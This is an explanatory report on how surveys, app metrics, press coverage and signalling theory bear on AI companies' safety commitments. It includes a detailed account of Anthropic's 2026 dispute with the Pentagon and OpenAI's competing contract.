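# How public and press views of AI companies' safety commitments affect their reputation and market position

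## How outsiders judge an AI company on safety

A safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to limit, test, delay or disclose something about its AI in order to prevent harm. For example, a company may forbid certain uses of its models, or promise to test a model before release, hold it back if the tests go badly, and publish some of the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort the harms into deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots.

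People outside AI companies are badly placed to judge how much the companies' safety promises are worth. Someone who uses a chatbot for a week learns whether it writes decent emails, but almost nothing about whether its maker tested it properly or what the maker did with the results. People form opinions anyway, and some act on them by switching apps, signing contracts or quitting jobs, so it matters a good deal whether those opinions reward companies that are careful or companies that only sound careful.

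Most of the companies discussed here are American. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 started the chatbot boom, and later released Sora, a video-generation app. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models for anyone to download.

### Four kinds of commitment

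Some safety commitments limit how a model may be used. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Outsiders can read a company's usage policy and test whether its chatbot refuses forbidden requests, but they can't see what a large customer does with the model on its own systems unless the customer and the company have a public dispute.

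Some safety commitments set conditions for releasing a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, links the safeguards the company must have in place to what its models can do. Outsiders can read the policy and notice when its wording changes, but they can't see how carefully staff ran the required tests or how close the decision to release was.

A company can also promise staff or computing power for safety work. OpenAI said in July 2023 that it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Promises of this kind are probably the hardest to check. Brundage and colleagues list the allocation of computing power among the facts that an auditor could see only with special access.

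Finally, outsiders can look at published tests, such as the safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic release alongside new models. They can check that a report exists and sometimes rerun a test on the public version of the model. But companies rarely publish the exact test conditions, and readers cannot tell whether a company softened or left out a bad result.

Companies keep these promises unevenly. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on them. Twelve earned the point for advancing safety research, which a company can do in many ways. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Part of that gap may reflect differences in the companies' businesses, since Adobe and Salesforce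 have less to report than a company building the most powerful models. The paper's recommendations include fitting future commitments to each company's role, defining them clearly and letting the public verify them.

### Safety as a credence good

Economists have studied the problem of judging quality in more ordinary settings. A buyer can judge some products, such as clothes, before paying and others, such as wine, only after using them (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard example. The car runs again, but the driver still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

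Mechanics may cheat customers even when they face competition. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modeled two competing repair shops and found no equilibrium without fraud. They also cite evidence that customers' knowledge affects the service they get. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives, and in Athens, taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the route.

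AI safety loosely resembles car repair. Mechanics are usually tempted to do too much work, whereas AI companies are tempted to do too little testing, a problem that *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) calls undertreatment. An undertreated car breaks down again, but a badly tested model may work well for nearly everyone and fail rarely, or it may help one person harm another who never used it. Customers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that this leaves them exposed in the meantime. The same paper compares AI to aviation software, which passengers can't evaluate either. If buyers can't tell how risky a system is, they can't pay more for a safer one.

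Some facts about safety are harder for outsiders to check than others. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes credence attributes, which outsiders can work out with enough repeated observation, from "Potemkin" attributes, which nobody can identify without inside information. Bias is a credence attribute because researchers can send a chatbot thousands of questions and look for a pattern. The extent of a company's testing is a Potemkin attribute, since no number of questions to the chatbot will reveal it.

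In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers behave honestly if customers can verify what they received or if the law makes sellers liable for inadequate work, provided some further conditions hold, such as customers being alike. For AI, verification would mostly mean outside audits. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI companies, propose four levels of audit. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the top two, where auditors rely least on the company's word, are not yet feasible.

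### Costly signals and cheap talk

Without an audit, outsiders have to infer a company's intentions from what it does and says. The classic account of how that can work is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer can see job applicants' education but not their productivity. In his example, productive workers are worth 2 to the employer and unproductive workers are worth 1. Each unit of education costs an unproductive worker 1 but a productive worker only ½, because productive workers find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *t* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

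An unproductive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *t*, so they won't get it if *t* is more than 1. A productive worker ends up with 2 − *t*/2, so they will get it as long as *t* is less than 2. When *t* is between 1 and 2, education sorts the workers perfectly, even though in this example it teaches them nothing useful. If *t* is 0.8, everyone gets the education, so it no longer shows who is productive.

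A costly signal of safety is an act that a company would find too expensive if it didn't mean what it said. An expensive act is therefore convincing only if it would cost an insincere company more than a sincere one. Suppose a company delays a model by six months for more testing. Both a careful company and a careless one would lose sales, so the delay is informative only if the careful company loses less overall, perhaps because it expects to catch failures that it would otherwise pay for later. If the model was going to be late anyway, the company gets credit for the delay without losing any additional sales.

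A 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (who then sat on OpenAI's board) for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI. They define a costly signal a bit differently, as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if they back down. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- tying one's hands, for example with a public commitment to test models
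- sunk costs, such as money already spent on testing facilities
- instalment costs, which come due later, such as continuing verification
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but may earn back, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret

By this definition, a public promise can be a costly signal only if someone notices when the company breaks it and penalizes the company for doing so.

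Cheap talk is a statement that a company can make without giving anything up, so it proves little about the company's intentions. AI companies make many such statements. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. "Safe" and its variants appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024, while "ethics" and its variants never appeared more than seven times in a year. The counts show that OpenAI chose to present itself in terms of safety rather than ethics, but they don't measure whether its practices changed. They are also raw counts, so they rise when a company publishes more.

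Promises that are easy to make can still be true and useful to outsiders. Spence was writing about job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies make new promises with almost every model, so a company caught breaking one has reason to fear that people will discount the next, but only if people keep track of which promises were kept.

Safety-washing means presenting a company as safer than its conduct warrants. The word follows "greenwashing", where companies exaggerate how green they are, and "ethics washing", which Cihon and colleagues describe as stating ethical goals to improve a reputation without acting on them. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) gives the example of an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. That case is easy to spot, but safety-washing is much harder to detect when a company has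 a policy and a board and the doubt is about whether they ever change a decision. A sincere company and a safety-washing one can publish the same document, so the accusation is easy to make and hard to refute.

### Who is judging

Users see the product and the news. They can switch apps, often within minutes and at no cost, but they know little about how either app was tested. The wider public includes many people who don't use these products. They influence companies mostly through opinion polls and elections.

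Outsiders depend heavily on the press to judge an AI company's safety. Journalists can compare this year's policy with last year's, read court filings and talk to employees willing to leak. They can't inspect a company's internal tests, and a resignation or public fight makes a better story than a careful evaluation.

Business buyers are in a stronger position because they can ask questions before signing and write the answers into a contract. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on an AI model also bear some of the costs of safety problems, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and competition between them generally raises the provider's safety spending. Buyers still need a way to tell which model is safer. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues for third-party audits to check companies' own claims during procurement.

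Investors can supply or withhold money, and large ones can ask questions in private, though they too have trouble confirming that promised safeguards exist. Staff see the most and know whether the safety team got its computing resources. They can object, resign or go to the press, but many are bound by confidentiality agreements and own shares in the company. Only governments can compel disclosure or block a product. They are also large customers, so a government may want a safety commitment enforced in one setting and dropped in another.

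### What the usual measures capture

When a safety story breaks, the evidence about its effects usually comes from app data, and the most widely repeated figure is app-store rank. According to Apple's *App Store* (2025), a risk report that the company prepared under EU law, the top charts rank apps by downloads over roughly the past 24 hours. There are 175 separate national or regional storefronts, so an app can rank first in the United States and much lower in Brazil. *App store rank explained*, by the app-analytics company Apptopia, gives a different account, in which time spent in the app also counts and the calculation averages over four to seven days. Apptopia inferred this from outside Apple and published it some years earlier, so Apple's description deserves more weight. On either account, rank mainly reflects recent activity rather than the size of an app's user base.

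An app can lead the download chart with far fewer users than its rival. In an invented example, App A has 60 million daily users and App B has 1 million. Almost everyone who wants App A already has it, so it gets 100,000 downloads on Monday. App B is in the news and gets 150,000, which puts it first in the chart. If both keep up that pace for ten days and every downloader becomes a daily user, App B will have 2.5 million users and App A will have 61 million.

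The other common measures have their own gaps:

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | How many people were interested enough to install the app | Whether they ever opened it again |
| Uninstalls | Active rejection, often within days of a story | People who stop using the app but leave it on their phone |
| Daily active users | Habit, and roughly the size of the audience | Why people use it; app-only figures also leave out the website and business use |
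| Churn (the share of users who stop within a set period) | Whether new users stay | Anything recent, since the period has to pass first |
| Brand scores | General regard for a company | Which of its actions people are reacting to |
| Trust surveys | What people say they believe about a company | Whether they behave accordingly |

Percentage changes can make a small loss of users look large. News reports often give the day-over-day change, which is the percentage difference between one day's figure and the previous day's. If one user in 10,000 deletes an app on a normal day and three in 10,000 delete it the day after a scandal breaks, uninstalls have risen by 200%, but the app has kept 99.97% of its users that day.

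It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. SocialPeta's *App Rankings Explained*, another vendor's guide, warns against treating a chart position as a download count, or a download estimate as active use. But Apptopia credits its download estimates to its reconstruction of the ranking formula, so a high rank and a high estimate may not be independent evidence.

The app figures don't show why people install an app. Someone who installs Claude the day after a story about Anthropic might admire the company's stand, or might have just heard of it for the first time. Researchers can ask about motives in a survey. The results generalise best when they come from a probability sample, drawn at random from the whole population, because the margin of error is then known. Many quick polls about AI companies instead use volunteers from online panels, who may well be more interested in technology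 than the general population.

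## What surveys say about trust in AI companies

Surveys in 2026 consistently show that most Americans distrust AI companies, but the results seem to conflict on which company people trust more. A May ranking of company reputations placed Anthropic far above OpenAI. In an August poll, young Americans said they trusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, more than Anthropic's, Dario Amodei.

### Distrust of the whole industry

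The largest survey comes from Anthropic itself. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between November 1 and December 11, 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results in June. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

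Respondents also chose up to three things they thought would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. The most common answer was holding AI companies legally liable for harm (47%), followed by prioritizing safety over growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%). Liability, one of the remedies in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, can restrain a company even if nobody believes its promises.

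Anthropic has an interest in these results because it presents itself as a safety-minded company. It also chose the list of answers, and its announcement mentioned its own proposals for mandatory safety testing. But the 15% figure is unflattering to every AI company, and pollsters without that interest find similar distrust. The margin of sampling error is only 0.6 percentage points, though that doesn't account for any bias in who joins an online panel.

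Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center from February 17 to 23, using Pew's randomly recruited panel. About six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30 after warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 45% of adults nationwide had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and 24% had some or a lot. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a Gallup survey with Bentley University, 27% trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

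These percentages come from different questions, so they don't show that trust is higher in one poll than in another. Gallup's question covered every business that uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot. Anthropic's question was about who should make decisions, and a respondent could think an AI company is honest and still not want it to make them.

The wording of a question can even reverse the order in which institutions rank. In Anthropic's survey, AI companies ranked below the federal government. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May 6 survey in which the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28, counting those who said yes minus those who said no. The difference may partly reflect the roughly six months between the surveys, but people may also want the government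 to make the rules while doubting that it would use AI well itself.

It's less clear that distrust is growing. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52% of adults said in June that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, so the big rise came around the time of ChatGPT's release, and the figure has hardly changed through three years of pledges and scandals. Other measures have worsened recently. Laughlin reports that the share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Gallup found that trust in businesses among people under 30 fell from 30% to 20% in a year, although trust among all adults was still above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

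Britons have similar views. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that about three in five do not like the big AI companies, though YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular. People in some other countries are much more trusting. Morning Consult's net trust score for ChatGPT (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) was 18 in the United States and 11 in Britain, but 73 in India and 80 in Nigeria. The company behind ChatGPT has the same safety policies in all four countries, so most of the variation must come from something else.

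### Comparing Anthropic and OpenAI

The May ranking is the Axios Harris Poll 100, which Axios (2026) publishes with the polling firm Harris. In December 2025, Harris asked 6,226 Americans to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. The 100 companies named most often made the list. Between February 13 and March 3, 2026, Harris asked a new sample to rate the listed companies they knew at least somewhat, and about 325 people rated each one. The Washington Times (2026) noted that Anthropic made the list for the first time.

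YouGov's AI Index scores products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, among Americans who have heard of them. The August survey, by the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab, asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine technology executives, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. The scores below come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026).

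| Survey question | Who answered | What they judged | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris: overall reputation | Adults familiar with the company | The company | 15th of 100 | 68th of 100 |
| YouGov: general impression | Adults who had heard of the product | Claude, ChatGPT | 15.2 | 22.4 |
| YouGov: satisfaction | Probably customers | Claude, ChatGPT | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| CNBC: trust to act responsibly on AI | Adults aged 18 to 34 | Amodei, Altman | 24% | 31% |

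The Harris ranks probably exaggerate the difference between Nvidia and OpenAI. In Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), the chipmaker Nvidia ranked first with a score of 81.2 and OpenAI ranked 68th with 71.8, a gap of only 9.4 points. The score also covers more than safety or trust. It includes a company's "business trajectory" and its relevance to society, and a fast-growing company can do well on both without being careful.

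YouGov's impression score measures what people think of a product they have heard of, whether or not they have used it. ChatGPT also beats Claude on quality (15.6 to 10.0) and recommendation (17.9 to 10.5). Claude leads on satisfaction, the question closest to actual use. Claude may be the better product, but its customers are also a smaller group, many of whom presumably wanted an alternative to ChatGPT. A satisfied customer may be judging how well Claude writes code. YouGov's scores cover likability, accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction, and none of them isolates safety.

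The CNBC result looks worst for Anthropic, since about three quarters of young Americans distrusted Dario Amodei, while 69% distrusted Altman. The survey asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", and Wilkins (2026) reports the choices as "trust" and "don't trust" in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*. The published percentages for Altman and for Microsoft's Satya Nadella add up to 100, so there was no separate category for people who had never heard of them. Someone who doesn't recognize Amodei's name will probably choose "don't trust", which is reasonable but doesn't show the hatred described in Wilkins's headline.

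This could make Amodei score lower than Altman even if people who knew both men preferred Amodei. In an invented example, 25% of young people know who Amodei is and 60% of them trust him, while 12% of the rest choose "trust", so his total is 24% (15% plus 9%). In the same example, 80% know who Altman is and 36% of them trust him, while 12% of the rest choose "trust", so his total is about 31%. These totals match the real survey results, but Amodei may well be unpopular with people who know him too.

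### How few people know the companies

*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters from YouGov's panel to measure how many had heard of each company. The survey ran from March 13 to 20, a week or two after Harris finished collecting its ratings. At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, compared with 74% for OpenAI, 47% for Anthropic, 42% for DeepSeek and 15% for xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers had made up, which indicates that few respondents were ticking names at random.

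Anthropic had just been in the news for weeks because of its dispute with the Pentagon, but far fewer people had an opinion of it than had heard of it. Morning Consult asks US adults whether they trust each brand to do the right thing, with "don't know" as an option. The last column of the table below is calculated from Laughlin's figures for March and April 2026.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | Don't know or no opinion | Trust, among those with an opinion |
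|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |

Among all adults, Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly equal net trust, at 8 and 9 points. Anthropic leads by about seven points when people without an opinion are excluded. That fits the Harris result, because Harris also excluded people who didn't know the company.

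People who know of Anthropic also differ demographically from those who don't. Alvarez and colleagues found that awareness of the company was 26 points higher among voters with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less, 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, and about 12 points higher among men than women. Harris weights its ratings to match the adult population, but weighting can't correct for differences between people who follow AI news and people who don't.

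Young people are somewhat more aware of AI companies than older people, but most of them haven't used Claude recently. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports a separate survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, in which 20% had used Claude in the past month and 61% had used ChatGPT. Many young people who were asked the CNBC question were therefore judging the head of a company whose product they don't use.

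### The partisan split

Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but their views have since diverged. OpenAI's Harris score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Axios reports widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok too. Pew found the same change with a better sample. In February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were not confident that US companies would develop AI responsibly, while two years earlier the parties did not differ meaningfully.

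Most of the recent change in trust has come from Democrats. According to Laughlin, Democrats' average net trust in ten AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. In Gallup's data, however, Republicans had the largest one-year fall in trust in businesses' use of AI (from 41% to 35%), though they remained the most trusting group.

The Harris Poll attributes the split to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated wealth, and to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI. Pew's data support the second part of that explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats who weren't confident in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. If views of regulators depend this much on who is president, views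 of companies close to the president probably do too.

Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of only 1 point. John Gerzema, who runs Harris, said that all the AI firms in the poll except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". One plausible reason is that Democrats, who were growing less favorable to the industry, still liked a company that was fighting the Trump administration. If so, some of them would have been rewarding Anthropic for its safety commitments and others for opposing the administration, and a reputation score can't separate the two.

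The sample is also small for comparing parties. Of the 325 people who rated each company, perhaps 120 came from each party. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on a party gap is about 5 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap is then almost certainly real, but Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction.

Press reports sometimes exaggerate the partisan split over AI companies. The Washington Times wrote that Democrats "have almost no favorable view" of them. But in the poll it described, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. The parties also agree on much AI policy. In Anthropic's survey, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI.

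### Do people judge the companies by safety?

Some survey results suggest that people reward safer companies. Anthropic does well among people who know it. In Morning Consult's data, its net trust rose by 1.4 points in the year to April 2026, while OpenAI's fell by 2.2 points and xAI's by 5.5.

But safety doesn't explain the rest of the results well. Gemini gained 6 points over the same year, more than any other leading AI brand, and Gemini and Copilot are the most trusted brands among people with an opinion. Both belong to companies that nearly everyone had known for decades. In the CNBC survey, Elon Musk (30%) and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg (29%) scored higher than Amodei, and young Americans probably hadn't compared the three companies' safety policies.

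The company name used in a survey question also affects the answers. Of the 3,198 brands that Morning Consult tracks, xAI is the fifth most distrusted among people who have heard of it, yet its owner, SpaceX, was among Republicans' top-rated companies in the Harris poll (Axios, 2026).

People's reasons for disliking AI companies are also mixed. Morning Consult showed adults 16 negative statements about US AI companies and recorded the share who agreed with each. Most of them fall into four groups:

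- safety: the companies' products have spread misinformation (39%), they downplay legitimate concerns about risks (33%), people are developing unhealthy relationships with their products (31%), they are moving too fast (31%), their products have enabled or will enable mass surveillance (30%), their products could end human civilization (20%)
- jobs and the economy: their products threaten people's jobs (38%), creative industries (32%) and the broader economy (20%)
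- privacy: they misuse personal data (33%) and train AI on it without clear consent (32%)
- power and money: they put profit over the public good (31%) and have too much influence (30%)

Safety is clearly part of the public's complaint, but so are concerns such as job loss and privacy, which safety commitments barely address. Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey (64%), and 79% of Gallup's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. A company can test its models thoroughly and still sell software that replaces people. About seven in ten adults told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure, and a promise to delay a dangerous model doesn't make that information more secure.

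How many people say they worry about the most extreme risks depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 20% agreed with Morning Consult's statement about the end of civilization. People can be somewhat concerned about a possibility without agreeing that there is "a real risk" of it. Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The public may therefore respond better to promises about how customers can use a model than to promises about testing it for unintended behaviour.

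Only 13% of people in Morning Consult's survey agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products, the result most relevant to safety commitments. The same share agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks. The other 87% didn't necessarily disagree, since even the most popular positive statement on the list, that the companies make information easier to access, got only 31%. Still, more than twice as many people thought the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns as thought they sincerely want to limit harm.

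Amodei has acknowledged that the public distrusts AI companies. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), he wrote on X that the problem was "a crisis of trust" and traced it to doubts about large institutions that go back decades. Most of the evidence supports his explanation, although he has an obvious reason to prefer one that isn't about him. People seem to start from a low opinion of AI companies in general and apply it to the ones they don't know. The minority who know several companies distinguish between them, and safety may be one of their reasons, along with politics and how much they like the product.

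People are much more enthusiastic about rules that don't depend on companies keeping their promises. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. To find out whether people give a company any credit for its own promises, pollsters would need to ask people who know several AI companies to rate each one on safety and say what they based the rating on.

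## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

In early 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic publicly refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Unusually for a safety commitment, outsiders could see what Anthropic had promised, what it risked by keeping the promise, and what a competitor did the same week.

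### From the contract to the ban

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side disputed. The military's version of Anthropic's usage policy let it use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software or see what the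 military did with Claude.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft terms by email for three months. The emails were respectful, but both sides also argued their case in public.

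Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26.

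At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI had its own agreement with the Pentagon.

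The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it affected only customers who used Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon was still trying to reach a deal with the company it had just declared a threat to national security. That same morning, Michael had emailed Amodei new contract language and written that they were "very close here".

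### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a military procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early decision | March 26: blocked the government's actions during the case | April 8: left the designation in force during the case |
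| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic could do so. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't access it, change it or switch it off. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so it had to rely on its claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

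The Washington judges gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a national security risk. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, the judges in the majority, had indicated their reasoning at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" and reports Katsas's worry that it might not work as the government wants. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same feature of AI models, since every competitor's model shares it.

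On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

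As the rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Some contractors may still stop using Anthropic's products. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise them to consider whether to give up the products entirely.

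The status of Anthropic's government contracts is less clear. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts after the designation, but the government told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended, which she attributed to her injunction. Other parts of the government were keen to work with the company. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model.

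### Who should set the limits

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that today's AI models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. But he also wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that he had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable.

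Amodei objected to mass surveillance because of people's rights, and a promise to obey the law didn't satisfy him because, he argued, the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do this for the whole population at once.

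The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military operates. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would need to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Amodei had already said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that its limits covered broad types of use.

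Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made a more careful version of the Pentagon's argument. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but said it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Thayer's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being malicious, so it is still sound even though the claims about sabotage were not. A general planning an operation has good reason not to want to need a supplier's permission. That is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells office software to the military should have to stop using Claude.

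### OpenAI's contract and its amendment

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it had ruled out the same two uses, mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, as well as high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also said its contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

OpenAI has a good argument on enforcement. It planned to run its models in the cloud instead of handing them over, keep control of its safety software, and involve engineers with security clearances. Anthropic had no comparable way to notice if the military broke Anthropic's rules. But outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's safeguards work on a classified system.

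OpenAI's contract had weaker wording. It permitted "all lawful purposes", essentially what Anthropic had refused, and it barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI answered that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract doesn't allow. It also said that later changes in law or policy wouldn't loosen the limits, because the contract referred to the rules as they exist today. But in the passages OpenAI published, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the only rule with a version date.

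OpenAI's original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required the military to follow existing law. Those terms didn't clearly cover the bulk purchase of personal data, the example Amodei had given a day before the deal. After heavy criticism, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement. On March 2 the company published an amendment that bars the military from intentionally using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

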